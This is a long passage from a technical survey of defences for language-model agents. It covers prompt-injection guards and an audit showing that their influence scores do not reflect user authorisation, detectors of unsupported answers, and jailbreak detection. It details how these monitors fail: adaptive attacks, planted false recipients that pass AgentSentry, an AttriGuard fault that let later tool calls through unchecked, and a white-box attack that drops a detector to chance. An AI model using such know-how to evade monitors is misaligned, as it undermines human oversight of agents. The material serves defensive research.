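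A model can sometimes complete its task even after an intervention. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the three models completed 68 to 71% of ordinary tasks with CausalArmor and 72 to 86% without a guard.

All three guards did worse when more steps separated the planted text from the harmful action. In a set of 96 longer attacks, 11 succeeded against AgentSentry, 37 against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard.

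The developers also tested their guards against attackers who adapt to what they observe.

| Guard | Agent | Attack success under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.7% |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.6% (4 of 61) |
| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 9.8% (6 of 61) |
| AgentSentry | Qwen3-Max | 10.5% (2 of 19) |

Each study used different attackers and tasks, so the table cannot be used to rank the guards. In AttriGuard's own test, the same kind of attack succeeded in 30% of cases against PromptArmor on Gemini and in 82% against MELON, another guard that reruns the agent. No fixed attack had succeeded against either guard. The table's rates come from so few cases that the true rates could be much higher. For AgentSentry, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 33%.

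AgentSentry takes more time than CausalArmor. On ordinary tasks, Zhang and colleagues measured 2.2 times the latency and 2.5 times the tokens of an undefended agent, including the guard's own calls to the model. On attacked tasks, AgentSentry took 50.1 seconds and AttriGuard took 53.2, compared with 26.4 seconds with no defence.

### Moving a value without changing the permission

All these guards measure what influenced an action. In their August 2026 audit, Ahad and colleagues asked whether these measurements can show if the user authorised the action.

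They first applied their reconstruction of CausalArmor's score to 29 privileged actions from harmless benchmark tasks. When the user had supplied the necessary details, the user's request scored higher than every tool result in 75% of cases. When the agent had to look something up, this fell to 17%. Ordinary tasks that require a lookup therefore tend to resemble attacks, although the two groups of tasks also differed in other ways.

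To isolate the cause, Ahad and colleagues built 24 matched cases around four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to Slack and adding a participant to a calendar event. In one version of each case, the user's request contains a required value, such as Alice's account number, while in the other a legitimate tool returns that value. The user's permission and the final action are the same in both.

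The audit's score is the request's support for the action minus the untrusted text's support, so a lower score is more suggestive of an attack. Moving the value from the user's request to the tool result lowered the score in all 24 cases with both Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B as scorers. The score fell by an average of 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. With Llama, 0.43 of the fall came from lower support from the request and 0.75 from higher support from the tool result. At margin 0, the move changed the decision from "allow" to "flag" in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma, and never changed it from "flag" to "allow".

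Leave-one-out was working correctly here, since the tool result did supply the value. To test whether the score also responds to missing authorisation, the researchers replaced each action with an unauthorised one that used the same tool, such as a payment to Mallory. The unauthorised actions scored an average of 0.53 lower with Llama and 0.46 lower with Gemma than the authorised actions that relied on a tool, so the score contains some information about attacks. But on average, the harmless move shifted the score about twice as far as the loss of authorisation did.

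The pattern was less consistent in individual cases. The harmless move had the larger effect in 23 of 24 cases with Llama, but in only 14 with Gemma.

### Thresholds and semantic checks

Changing the margin does not solve the problem. Ahad and colleagues tried every threshold that could change a decision on 48 authorised and 48 unauthorised actions derived from the 24 cases.

| Scoring model and threshold | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
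|---|---|---|
| Llama, margin 0 | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Llama, no harmless case flagged | 0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma, margin 0 | 72.9% | 91.7% |
| Gemma, no harmless case flagged | 0% | 37.5% |

Avoiding all false alarms on these cases means missing between five-eighths and three-quarters of the unauthorised actions. Attacks are rare in real use, so at margin 0's false alarm rates, almost every alarm would be false.

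*AgentWatcher* (2026) uses influence only to select which text to check. It finds the part of the context that most influenced an action. A second language model then uses the user's task, the proposed action and a set of written rules to decide whether that part contains an injected instruction. Because the second model doesn't read the whole context, it needs less computation and should be more accurate.

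In the audit, AgentWatcher worked fairly well when the external text agreed with the user's request, flagging 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and only 4 of 24 authorised ones. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 24 unauthorised actions and all 24 authorised ones. Flagging a context that contains an attack is defensible, but it lets an attacker interrupt legitimate work by planting an instruction that the agent would have ignored.

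In a separate test on 200 tasks, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 16% to 0%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 60% to 28%. Part of the drop in completed tasks may come from the surrounding software, which responds to an alarm by canceling the pending call and deleting earlier tool results that the agent may still need.

### Why AttriGuard blocked more authorised actions

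AttriGuard should handle a lookup better because its rewriting keeps the facts. Ahad and colleagues ran it 240 times on authorised actions and 240 times on unauthorised ones, and it blocked 47.1% and 36.3% of them respectively. The difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 36 points more blocking of authorised actions to 15 points more blocking of unauthorised ones. Still, the result is no evidence that the guard blocks unauthorised actions more often.

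| Stage | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Identical call in the rerun, so allowed automatically | 70 of 240 | 138 of 240 |
| Sent to the language model judge | 169 of 240 | 101 of 240 |
| Blocked by the judge | 112 of 169 (66%) | 86 of 101 (85%) |

The judge was stricter with unauthorised actions, but fewer of them reached it. More than half passed automatically because the rerun had produced the same call. AttriGuard treats the rerun as a safe reference, so if the rerun also proposes the payment to Mallory, the guard counts the match as evidence that the payment is legitimate. The rerun may have produced the same calls because the rewriting left enough of the planted instruction to steer it too, but the audit does not establish this.

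### What happened when the agent carried on

The tests above cover only the guard's decision. Ahad and colleagues also ran complete tasks with AttriGuard to see what the agent eventually did. They used 14 benchmark tasks with three kinds of external text: ordinary text, text that agreed with the user's request and text that conflicted with it. They ran each combination five times with the guard on and five times with it off, for a total of 420 runs.

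When the text conflicted with the request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. The authorised outcome rose from 54.3% to 67.1%, although this increase could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that AttriGuard would reduce authorised outcomes more when the text conflicted with the request, but they found the opposite.

The live result is much better than the blocking figures suggest, partly because a blocked agent can try again. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals in the runs with conflicting text, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user had asked. But it also blocked nine authorised proposals by mistake, and in all nine runs the agent failed to achieve the outcome the user intended.

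The live runs also exposed a fault in the tested version of AttriGuard. After some interventions, the guard let the agent's next tool calls through without checking them. This affected 18 of 168 privileged calls, and two of those 18 produced the unauthorised outcome. A small patch fixed the problem in a controlled test, and the researchers have reported the fault to the developers.

Measures of task success, such as benign utility scores, can miss these failures. In 13 of the 420 runs, the benchmark counted the task as complete although the authorised action had not taken effect. In a related test, three models regenerated a single privileged action while the rest of the task stayed the same. In 23 of 78 comparisons, the benchmark still reported success although the action had changed. In 22 of those 23, the model used the right tool but with different details.

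### The limits of the audit and of the guards

Ahad and colleagues built the 24 cases to separate influence from permission, so the results do not show how often the problem arises in practice. They also wrote the unauthorised actions and had the models score them, whereas in a real attack the agent would have to choose such an action. The live study used only one conflicting instruction, which did not change in response to the guard.

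They found no released code for the part of CausalArmor they wanted to test, so they rebuilt its score from the paper. Differences in how they divided or formatted the context could affect the exact figures, but are less likely to affect the direction of the main result, because any accurate measure of influence should follow a value from the request to the tool.

AttriGuard does not cover attacks that change only the agent's written answer, or tasks in which the user lets a document that an attacker can edit determine what the agent does, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file." Its evaluation therefore leaves out 4 of the 96 user tasks and 62 of the 944 attack cases in AgentDojo. The paper also reports that every successful adaptive attack was aimed at an action that could plausibly have been a step in the user's task.

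AgentSentry looks for instructions, so it can miss false information. Both adaptive attacks that got past it supplied a wrong recipient as ordinary information. Kim and colleagues recommend combining CausalArmor with restricted tools, user confirmation for risky actions and rate limits, rather than relying on it alone.

These exclusions come close to normal use, as the landlord's notice shows. The user told the agent to follow the notice precisely, so the notice was supposed to determine what the agent did. The rent increase and the planted payment came from the same file, and a score for the whole file cannot show that the user meant to permit only the rent increase.

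### Recording what the user permitted

Ahad and colleagues conclude that a guard has to check authority separately from influence. To check authority, the guard needs an explicit record of what the user permitted, which the system makes before the agent reads any external content. For the payment to Alice, the record might look like this.

| Part of the action | What the user permitted |
|---|---|
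| Tool | One bank transfer |
| Recipient | Alice |
| Amount | £50 |
| Account number | The number that the bank's own lookup returns for Alice |

With this record, the guard can allow the payment to Alice no matter how much the lookup influenced it, and it can block a payment to Mallory even if the scores look normal. Attribution is still useful for the last row, where the permission depends on the source. If the account number came from an email instead of the bank's lookup, a high score for the email would expose the substitution. Neither the record nor the scores would show that the bank's own data was wrong.

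AgentSentry includes a partial check of this kind. After an alarm, it allows an action only if the operator's policy permits the tool and each sensitive detail has support in the user's request, the system's trusted records or the cleaned text. Because the cleaned text counts as support, a false recipient that reads like a fact can still pass the check.

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich researchers proposed in 2025, turns the user's request into a restricted plan before the agent sees outside data. No attack succeeded against it in AttriGuard's comparison. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 38% of ordinary tasks, compared with 58% for the undefended agent, and took 165 seconds per task under attack instead of 11.

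Much of that loss comes from requests that users cannot fully specify in advance. Someone who asks an agent to deal with a landlord's notice does not yet know what it says. The record could set limits, such as allowing changes to the existing rent payment but no new payees, and the agent could ask the user about anything outside them. AttriGuard likewise suggests replacing blocks with a quick confirmation, which would also let users approve legitimate actions that the guard now stops.

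## Detecting unsupported and harmful answers from attention and relevance scores

Most language model output is text for people to read, and it can do harm without any tool call, either by stating something that its source does not contain or by helping with a dangerous request. Most detectors for unsupported statements start from the idea that a statement is less likely to rest on the source if the model attends mainly to its own earlier words while writing it.

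### The lookback ratio

The lookback ratio turns this idea into a number for each attention head. For the response token at position $t$, and head $h$ in layer $\ell$, it is

$$\rho^{\ell,h}_t = \frac{\bar{A}_p}{\bar{A}_p + \bar{A}_r},$$

where $\bar{A}_p$ is the head's average attention weight on a prompt token and $\bar{A}_r$ is its average weight on a token the model has already written.

The formula uses averages per token, so the ratio depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens, the model has written 50, and a head gives 60% of its attention to the prompt and 40% to the written tokens. The averages are 0.0006 and 0.008, and the ratio is 0.07. With the same split after 500 written tokens, the ratio would be 0.43. A fixed threshold would therefore treat the start and end of an answer differently, even if the model used the source in the same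 way throughout.

In 2024, Chuang and colleagues built a detector called Lookback Lens on this ratio. It calculates the ratio for every head, which gives 1,024 numbers per token for Llama-2-7B, and averages each head's ratio over short windows of text. A logistic regression classifier then uses a weighted sum of these averages, with learned weights, to estimate whether the window contains an unsupported statement.

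In later tests, Lookback Lens did not always work on new tasks. In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on question answering and tested them on summaries, then did the reverse. The table gives AUROC for Llama-2-7B. Paired figures come from two test datasets.

| Detector | Trained on questions, tested on summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on questions |
|---|---|---|
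| Lookback Lens, as published | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| Lookback Lens, original classifiers on new data | 66.6%, 63.5% | 50.6%, 50.6% |
| Lookback Lens, retrained | 64.3%, 68.1% | 52.3%, 52.1% |
| AggTruth | 67.0%, 71.0% | 72.4%, 66.0% |

In one direction, Lookback Lens was barely better than chance. Matys and colleagues point out that it counts attention to the whole prompt, including the system prompt and the question, so changing the prompt's format may affect it.

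### Attention to the passage alone

AggTruth counts only the attention that each head gives to the supplied passage. The researchers tried four ways to reduce those weights to one number per head:

- the sum of the weights;
- their entropy, which measures how widely the head spreads its attention;
- the average similarity between the head's weights and those of the other heads in its layer;
- the distance between the head's weights and the layer's average.

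The sum was the most consistent across models and is the fastest to compute. It falls as an answer gets longer because the passage becomes a smaller share of the text, so AggTruth can give the classifier that share as an extra input.

A model computes its attention weights before it picks the next token, so the weights are the same whichever token it picks. The token affects attention only at the next step, when the model takes it as input. AggTruth therefore describes each token with the attention from one step later, so a monitor of this design can judge a token only after the model has started on the next one.

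GPT-4o labeled the unsupported tokens in answers from four models to create training data for AggTruth. AggTruth classifies overlapping windows of eight tokens and counts a window as unsupported if it contains any unsupported token.

Matys and colleagues also trained probes on the models' activations. On Llama-2-7B, the probes scored 94 to 98% on held-out examples from their training dataset, but only 57 to 71% on a different task. AggTruth scored lower on held-out examples, at 80 to 89%, but dropped less on the different task. The pattern varied by model. A probe trained on summaries from Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.0% on one question-answering dataset, compared with 76.6% for AggTruth, but on a second dataset the probe scored 76.8% and AggTruth 85.3%. On Gemma-2-9B, a probe on the last layer fell to 31.6%, so it mostly ranked supported text as more suspicious than unsupported text.

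AggTruth's advantage over Lookback Lens is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers tried several rules for choosing which attention heads to use, and the main results are for the rule that did best on the test sets. An operator would have to choose the heads without seeing the test results. When all heads are used, AggTruth's score on one set of summaries drops from 67.0% to 58.2%, below the retrained Lookback Lens.

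### Message passing on attention graphs

In the earlier example, the model copies a man's birth year from a source and then states his age. When it writes "34", it may attend mostly to the "1990" it has already written, so the lookback ratio is low even though the age follows from the source. A detector could avoid wrongly flagging the age as unsupported if it also took into account the model's attention to the source when it wrote "1990".

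*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom et al., 2025) proposes CHARM, a method that can in principle follow such chains. CHARM treats every token as a node in a graph and links two tokens if any head's attention from one to the other exceeds 0.05. Each link carries the attention weights from all heads in all layers. Each node carries the token's attention to itself and, in one version, the model's activations at that token.

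A graph neural network then passes messages along the links. In each round, a node receives a message from every token it attends to, computed from that token's numbers and the link's weights, and uses these messages to update its own numbers. After two rounds, a node has information from tokens two links away. A final layer turns each node's numbers into a score. Frasca and colleagues prove that, for texts of limited length, one round can approximate the lookback ratio as closely as desired, so CHARM can learn Lookback Lens as a special case.

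CHARM was tested on two kinds of error. The first two columns of AUROC figures below are for unsupported tokens in answers and summaries that Llama-2-7B wrote from a supplied text. The other three are for errors in whole answers by Mistral-7B, on film facts, pronoun resolution without gender bias, and arithmetic.

| Detector | Questions | Summaries | Film facts | Pronouns | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
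| Best activation probe | 73.0% | 71.3% | 77.0% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Lookback Lens | 71.9% | 74.4% | | | |
| CHARM, attention only | 74.8% | 75.4% | 80.3% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| CHARM, attention and activations | 72.2% | 70.9% | 79.7% | 77.8% | 80.8% |

Attention alone worked best for detecting departures from a supplied text, and adding activations made the detector worse. Frasca and colleagues suspect that the activations led it to learn accidental patterns in the training data. Activations did help it detect pronoun and arithmetic errors, which makes sense because those errors can occur even when the model attends to the source.

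CHARM's gains over simpler detectors are small and did not carry over reliably to new data. When the detectors were trained on questions and tested on summaries, Lookback Lens scored 68.6% and CHARM 64.1%. When they were trained on summaries and tested on questions, CHARM scored 65.5% and Lookback Lens 62.0%. Even on the kind of data CHARM was trained on, most of its alarms would be false at many thresholds. Its precision, averaged over the range of recall, was 40% for questions and 23% for summaries.

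The graph adds little to the running time. The 0.05 cut-off removes about 91% of the possible links without reducing accuracy, and scoring takes about a millisecond once the attention weights are available.

### Relevance scores and units of meaning

Relevance propagation can replace attention as the measure of what a statement depends on. Its raw token scores are noisy because many words in an answer, such as "the", "which" and "starts from", only connect other words. These words depend mainly on the sentence they are in, whether or not the source supports that sentence.

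In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) call these linking tokens and distinguish them from substantive tokens, which carry the content. They hypothesize that unsupported statements arise when a model produces substantive tokens the way it normally produces linking tokens, from the text it has just written. Their detector, SIRG, works in five steps.

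1. It splits the source into fragments, mostly sentences, and the answer into lines.
2. It uses relevance propagation to score how much each answer token depended on every earlier token.
3. It extracts the substantive words, such as nouns, verbs, names and negations, and combines their scores into one weight for each pair of fragments.
4. It links each answer fragment to the earlier fragments with the highest weights, which may be in the source or in the answer itself.
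5. A small language model reads the answer fragment together with the linked fragments and judges whether they agree. If the share of bad fragments exceeds a threshold, SIRG flags the whole answer.

The weight from a source fragment $s$ to an answer fragment $a$ is

$$W_{a,s} = \max_{w \in s} \frac{1}{|E_a|}\sum_{e \in E_a} r_{e,w},$$

where $E_a$ is the set of substantive words in $a$ and $r_{e,w}$ is the relevance of word $w$ to word $e$. Suppose an answer fragment has two substantive words, whose relevance scores for "Friday" in the source are 0.6 and 0.2, and for "open" are 0.1 and 0.3. The averages are 0.4 and 0.2, so the weight is 0.4. Taking the maximum prevents a long source sentence from diluting the one word that mattered.

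Hu and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the unsupported statements, SIRG scored 76.6% for Llama-7B and 81.8% for Llama-13B. LRP4RAG, an earlier detector that gives relevance scores to a classifier without grouping them by meaning, scored 73.5% and 75.9%. On a second dataset, SIRG scored 89.7% and LRP4RAG 80.8% for one Qwen model, but the gap was only 82.2% to 81.7% for a smaller one.

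The RAGTruth comparison seems to mix recall of unsupported answers with recall of supported ones. SelfCheckGPT, a baseline that compares several answers to the same question, has a recall of 83.53% for Llama-7B, which matches 426 of the 510 unsupported answers. LRP4RAG's recall of 75.78% matches 363 of the 479 supported answers. Hu and colleagues also describe SIRG's recall as that of correct answers, so it is probably comparable with LRP4RAG's recall but not with SelfCheckGPT's. If SIRG's scores do refer to supported answers, its precision of 73.6% for Llama-7B means that about a quarter of the answers it passed contained an unsupported statement.

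Hu and colleagues also found, in a test on 100 examples, that deleting the most relevant fragments affected the output much more than deleting random ones. It is less clear how much the relevance scores help detection, because a language model that reads text makes the final decision. That model did best with 15 linked fragments, and worse when an automatic rule selected only the one or two with the highest weights. The main comparisons do not include the same language model with fragments chosen by a simpler method, such as matching words.

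SIRG needs a backward pass for every token of the answer, so it is better suited to checking finished answers than to running during generation. But unlike the attention-based classifiers, it shows a reviewer which fragments each statement depended on.

### Bottlenecks in the attention graph

In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) look for a different failure, in which information from many tokens has to pass through a single token. If later tokens pay little attention to that token, or attend mainly to themselves, much of the context is lost.

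The researchers first measured this with Forman-Ricci curvature, which is low for a link when traffic between two parts of a graph depends heavily on it. In Llama-3.1-8B, most heads in the last five layers had lower curvature when the answer was wrong. Curvature is slow to compute on long texts, so the detector uses two substitutes. The first is the total attention that two linked tokens give to other tokens. If one token gives 0.3 and the other 0.6, the link scores 0.9. The detector keeps the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of these scores for every head. The second substitute is the entropy of each head's attention. A linear classifier combines the percentiles and entropies.

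Jalilifard and colleagues tested the detector on four models and two sets of questions, at two sampling temperatures. Its AUROC averages 80.4% over the 16 combinations. An earlier method based on the eigenvalues of the attention graph averages 77.5%, and EigenScore, which requires several generated answers, averages 77.3%. The new detector was best in 13 of the 16, so the paper's claim that it consistently outperformed the baselines is slightly too strong.

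The signs of an error differed between models. In Llama and Mistral, attention was more spread out during wrong answers, while in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, tokens attended more to themselves. Jalilifard and colleagues describe both patterns as impaired context sharing, but an explanation that fits both more and less spread is hard to test. A monitoring rule learned on one model could therefore give reversed results on another.

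The questions in these tests came without a source text, so the models answered from memory. The researchers acknowledge that their measures cannot distinguish a bottleneck from a gap in the model's knowledge. A classifier that detects either kind of uncertainty can still be useful, but its operator cannot infer from a detection that the model overlooked something in its context.

### Which errors attention can reveal

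The lookback ratio and AggTruth are meant to detect statements that did not draw on the supplied text. Such statements can still be true, and a statement that did draw on the text can be false.

If a retrieved page gives the wrong date for a battle and the model copies it, the detector will probably not flag the answer, because the model used the page just as it would for a correct answer. False information that an attacker plants in a document would therefore also pass this check.

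A model might add a correct fact from memory that the source leaves out. In the version of the RAGTruth data that Bar-Shalom and colleagues extended to more models, this counts as an error. For example, the labelling model marked an accurate explanation of DNA replication as unsupported because it was not in the passage. Flagging such additions is right for a contract summary, but it would annoy someone who wanted a general explanation.

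*Misread sources.* In another example from the same data, an article reported that B.B. King had 30 Grammy nominations, and the summary called him a "15-time Grammy winner". The model may well have attended to the right sentence and still got the fact wrong. A high lookback ratio would be misleading here, so a detector needs another signal or has to compare the summary with the article, as SIRG does.

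When the model has no source document, the detectors can only pick up patterns that tend to accompany errors. The results on film facts and on questions answered from memory show that such patterns exist, but low attention to a document cannot explain them.

### What attribution adds to jailbreak detection

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) detects jailbreak prompts from the model's confidence in the first token of its reply, measured as the probability of the most likely token. The method puts a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", before the user's prompt. This raises the model's confidence more on harmless prompts than on jailbreaks, and the detector flags a prompt if the confidence is below a threshold.

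The detector also divides the logits by a temperature before it computes the confidence. This can change which of two prompts looks more suspicious. The top token has a probability of 0.73 with logits of 10, 9 and 1, and 0.79 with logits of 10, 8 and 8. At a temperature of 2, these probabilities become 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses. This scaling helps if jailbreaks leave many alternatives with similar logits, as Chen and colleagues observed.

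Across six models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and four groups of attacks, the AUROC ranged from 75 to 99%. The added instruction was essential in some cases. On Vicuna-13B, one kind of optimised attack produced more confident replies than harmless prompts did, so confidence without the instruction had an AUROC of only 5%. Adding the instruction raised it to 94%. Processing a set of harmless prompts took 396 seconds with the detector and 394 without it.

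Chen and colleagues used attribution only afterwards, as an explanation. They used gradient saliency to measure how much the added instruction influenced the first token of Vicuna-7B's replies, and found that it had more influence when the prompt was harmless. This fits the expected pattern for a jailbreak, in which the operator's instructions lose influence over the output. But they did not use the saliency scores to flag attacks, so the analysis does not show how well the scores would detect them.

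The detector also fails against an attacker who knows how it works and has access to the model. Such an attack lowered its AUROC on Vicuna-7B to 48%. Attacks that the researchers optimised in the same way on other models were still easy to detect, with an AUROC of about 89 to 90%. The harmless prompts came from general instruction and question-answering datasets, so differences in style may also explain some of the measured success.

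An alarm on a long prompt raises a further question, which is what part of the prompt caused it. The detector's own score can serve as the target of an attribution. For a detector that adds up attention and applies a linear classifier, as the simplest version of AggTruth does, the split is exact. If $w_{\ell h}$ is the classifier's weight for a head and $a_{\ell h,i}$ is that head's attention to token $i$, then

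$$\text{score} = b + \sum_i c_i, \qquad c_i = \sum_{\ell,h} w_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h,i},$$

where $b$ is a constant. Adding up the contributions $c_i$ over a pasted document gives the document's share of the alarm. The lookback ratio does not split in this way because it involves a division. For that detector, or for a neural network, an operator could apply leave-one-out to the detector's score.

These contributions explain why the detector raised an alarm, but not necessarily why the model gave its answer. A document might account for most of an alarm because it resembles text that accompanied attacks in the training data, even if it had no effect on the answer. The contributions are still useful for finding out why a harmless prompt set off an alarm.

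### LEMON and the transfer to new models

Like activation probes, all the trained detectors described above need labelled examples from each model they monitor. Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed LEMON to detect both unsupported and harmful answers from models it was not trained on.

They first show why an ordinary attention-based detector does not transfer between models. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers with 32 heads each. Given data about a restaurant that closes on Mondays, both models wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday. The researchers calculated the lookback ratio of every head for the token "Sunday" in each answer. The correlation between the ratios of heads in the same position in the two models was 0.04. Head 13 in layer 30, for example, had nearly the highest possible ratio in Llama and almost zero in Mistral. For 104 unsupported words that appeared in both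 models' answers, the correlations averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, along with the weights applied to their outputs, doesn't change the function the layer computes. Two models can therefore learn similar heads in different positions, so a classifier that relies on head 13 in one model may rely on the wrong head in another.

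LEMON avoids this by applying the same small network to every head and then averaging the results:

$$\hat{y}_n = \text{MLP}\left(\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h} \mathbf{h}_n^{\ell,h}\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_n^{\ell,h}$ is what the network has computed for position $n$ from one head, $L$ and $H$ are the numbers of layers and heads, and MLP is a small neural network that produces the score. The order of the heads does not affect the average. Processing each head before averaging preserves information that a plain average of attention would lose. For example, two heads with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two heads with weights of 0.5 each, but if the network squares the weights first, the averages are 0.41 and 0.25.

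Treating layers this way is harder to justify, because their order matters. Bar-Shalom and colleagues ignore absolute layer numbers as an approximation, since models have different depths. A second version of LEMON also exchanges information between heads and layers, still without depending on the order of the heads.

The rest of the design resembles CHARM's. LEMON builds a graph from attention weights above 0.1, passes messages along it and adds a small transformer that processes the whole sequence so far. To save computation, it merges the prompt into one node and groups the response into windows of eight tokens. It also uses the probability the model assigned to each token it generated.

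### How well LEMON transfers

In the main test, the researchers trained LEMON on five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been the test model. The table gives average AUROC for detecting unsupported statements in RAGTruth's summaries, answers and business descriptions (first column) and for detecting jailbreaks (second column).

| Detector | Unsupported statements | Jailbreaks |
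|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 59.8% | |
| Attention to the instructions | | 58.5% |
| Lookback Lens | 51.5% | |
| Lookback Lens with heads matched between models | 57.1% | |
| Activation probe | 51.4% | 47.2% |
| CHARM | 48.1% | 50.1% |
| LEMON, heads processed separately | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| LEMON, information shared between heads | 67.8% | 65.0% |

The other learned detectors were close to chance on new models. A version of LEMON without the special treatment of attention heads reached only 58.7%, so the design, not just the larger network, explains much of the improvement.

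However, attention accounts for only part of LEMON's 9.6-point lead over token probability. A network trained only on the sequence of token probabilities reached 64.5%, and LEMON reached 65.6% with the attention graph but no probabilities. Roughly half of the lead therefore came from learning to interpret probabilities better, which does not require access to the model's attention.

The largest gain, 14 points, comes from a test on ten more models and two new datasets of questions that the models answered from memory. LEMON averaged 67.7%, and token probability averaged 53.8%. Token probability was the only baseline, and a network trained on probabilities might have closed some of the gap. Each combination of model and dataset had at most 100 test examples. On one model, Phi-4-mini, LEMON did worse than token probability. LEMON was trained on departures from a supplied text, yet it worked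 about as well on these questions, which had no supplied text.

In total, the tests cover 16 models and six datasets, counting RAGTruth's three tasks separately. The models have between 135 million and 13 billion parameters and date from 2023 to 2025, so the results do not show that LEMON would transfer to today's much larger models.

The labels are another source of uncertainty. For three of the six models in the main test, Qwen2.5-32B marked the unsupported statements. In a check of 90 examples, it rarely missed real errors but often flagged statements that the source supported, especially in long lists.

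### Stopping an answer partway through

LEMON uses only the tokens written so far, so a passage gets the same score during generation as in the finished answer. It could score every token, but the experiments on unsupported statements used windows of eight tokens. A monitor can therefore stop the answer as soon as a window's score crosses a threshold.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured how this affects the text that users receive. For Llama-2-13B's answers to questions, they set the threshold so that users still received 90% of the text on average. The unsupported share of that text fell by more than 43%, and users received 73% of the answers in full. LEMON gave a better trade-off than token probability in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and task. The measure does not account for whether a shortened answer is still useful, as when a description stops just before the opening hours that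 the user asked for.

Monitoring added little time per token. In the version that processes heads separately, it added 2.6 milliseconds, of which the LEMON detector took 0.3. Extracting the attention weights and updating the graph took the rest. The researchers measured this on a single example.

The jailbreak test is much narrower. LEMON predicts from the prompt alone whether the attack will succeed, so the test doesn't measure whether it could stop a harmful answer partway through. Each of the 3,000 prompts contained a harmful request followed by the same optimised string, which worked on 8% of requests for one model and 52% for another. The test included no harmless prompts, so the AUROC measures how well LEMON predicts which harmful requests a model will comply with, not how often it would flag ordinary users. LEMON's gain over the simple measure of attention to the instructions was also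 uneven, and on two of the six models that measure beat the version of LEMON with the best average.

### Explanations or classifiers

The lookback ratio alone gives a rough explanation, because a low value means that the model attended little to the prompt, and a person can check that against the attention weights. Logistic regression makes the result harder to explain because it can give any head a positive or negative weight. A detector could treat one head's attention to the source as a sign of error, and the operator would have no simple explanation for it. Matys and colleagues found that most heads did attend more to the passage when the answer was supported, which gives some support to reading low attention as a warning sign, but their classifiers could also use the heads that didn't fit this pattern.

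LEMON is further from an explanation. Its score for a window of text does not identify a passage, and the researchers did not test whether changing the attention it relies on would change the error. They leave using it to find important attention heads to future work. LEMON is best described as a classifier that takes attention as input, and its accuracy is evidence of predictive value but not of faithfulness.

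The choice between activation probes and attention-based detectors depends on what data the operator has. With labelled examples from the same model and a similar task, a probe comes within a few points of the best attention-based detector and needs no attention weights. Labels from a new model also remove most of LEMON's advantage over Lookback Lens on that model. With ten labelled examples, a classifier trained on LEMON's internal features scored 2.2 points higher than one trained on lookback ratios, and with more examples the two were about equal. LEMON is therefore most useful for a new model whose mistakes nobody has labelled yet.

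An operator has to run a separate computation to find which source an error came from. LEMON can run throughout the answer and flag a suspicious window, and a slower method such as DeltaTrace can then measure how much each source passage influenced that window. If no passage influenced it, the statement probably came from the model's memory or its own earlier text. If a passage did influence it, a reviewer can compare the statement with that passage to see whether the model misread it.

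## Detecting faulty reasoning steps from a graph of the computation

A monitor can trace a fraudulent payment to an email, but a wrong reasoning step often has no such source. If a model reads 14 + 7 and writes 22, it had the right numbers but added them incorrectly, so removing parts of its context would reveal little. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) introduces Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), a method released by Meta in October 2025 that looks for errors in the processing itself. For each step, CRV builds a computation graph, which shows the internal features that led to an output and how they influenced one another. Most of the nodes are parts of the network, whereas the nodes in CAGE's graphs are pieces of text.

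### How CRV works

1. **Replace parts of the network.** Each layer of the model has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things. CRV therefore trains a transcoder for each layer, a substitute that learns to give the same output as the MLP through a much larger set of features:

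$$f = \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the largest values. CRV's transcoders have 131,072 features per layer, and at most 128 are active for any token. Because so few are active, a person can often recognise what a feature stands for, such as multiplication.

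2. **Trace influence back from the output.** The nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. The link from feature $s$ to node $t$ has the weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the feature's activity and $w_{s \to t}$ is its effect on $t$ per unit of activity. If a multiplication feature has an activity of 3 and an effect of 0.5 on the logit of "Multiply", it contributes 1.5 to that logit.

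3. **Summarise the graph in numbers.** CRV keeps the nodes and links that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. It then counts the active features in each layer, averages their activity and influence, and measures the graph's shape, for example how densely its nodes connect. It also records how confident the model is in the next token.

4. **Classify the step.** A gradient boosting classifier, which adds up many small decision trees, uses these numbers to estimate whether the step is wrong.

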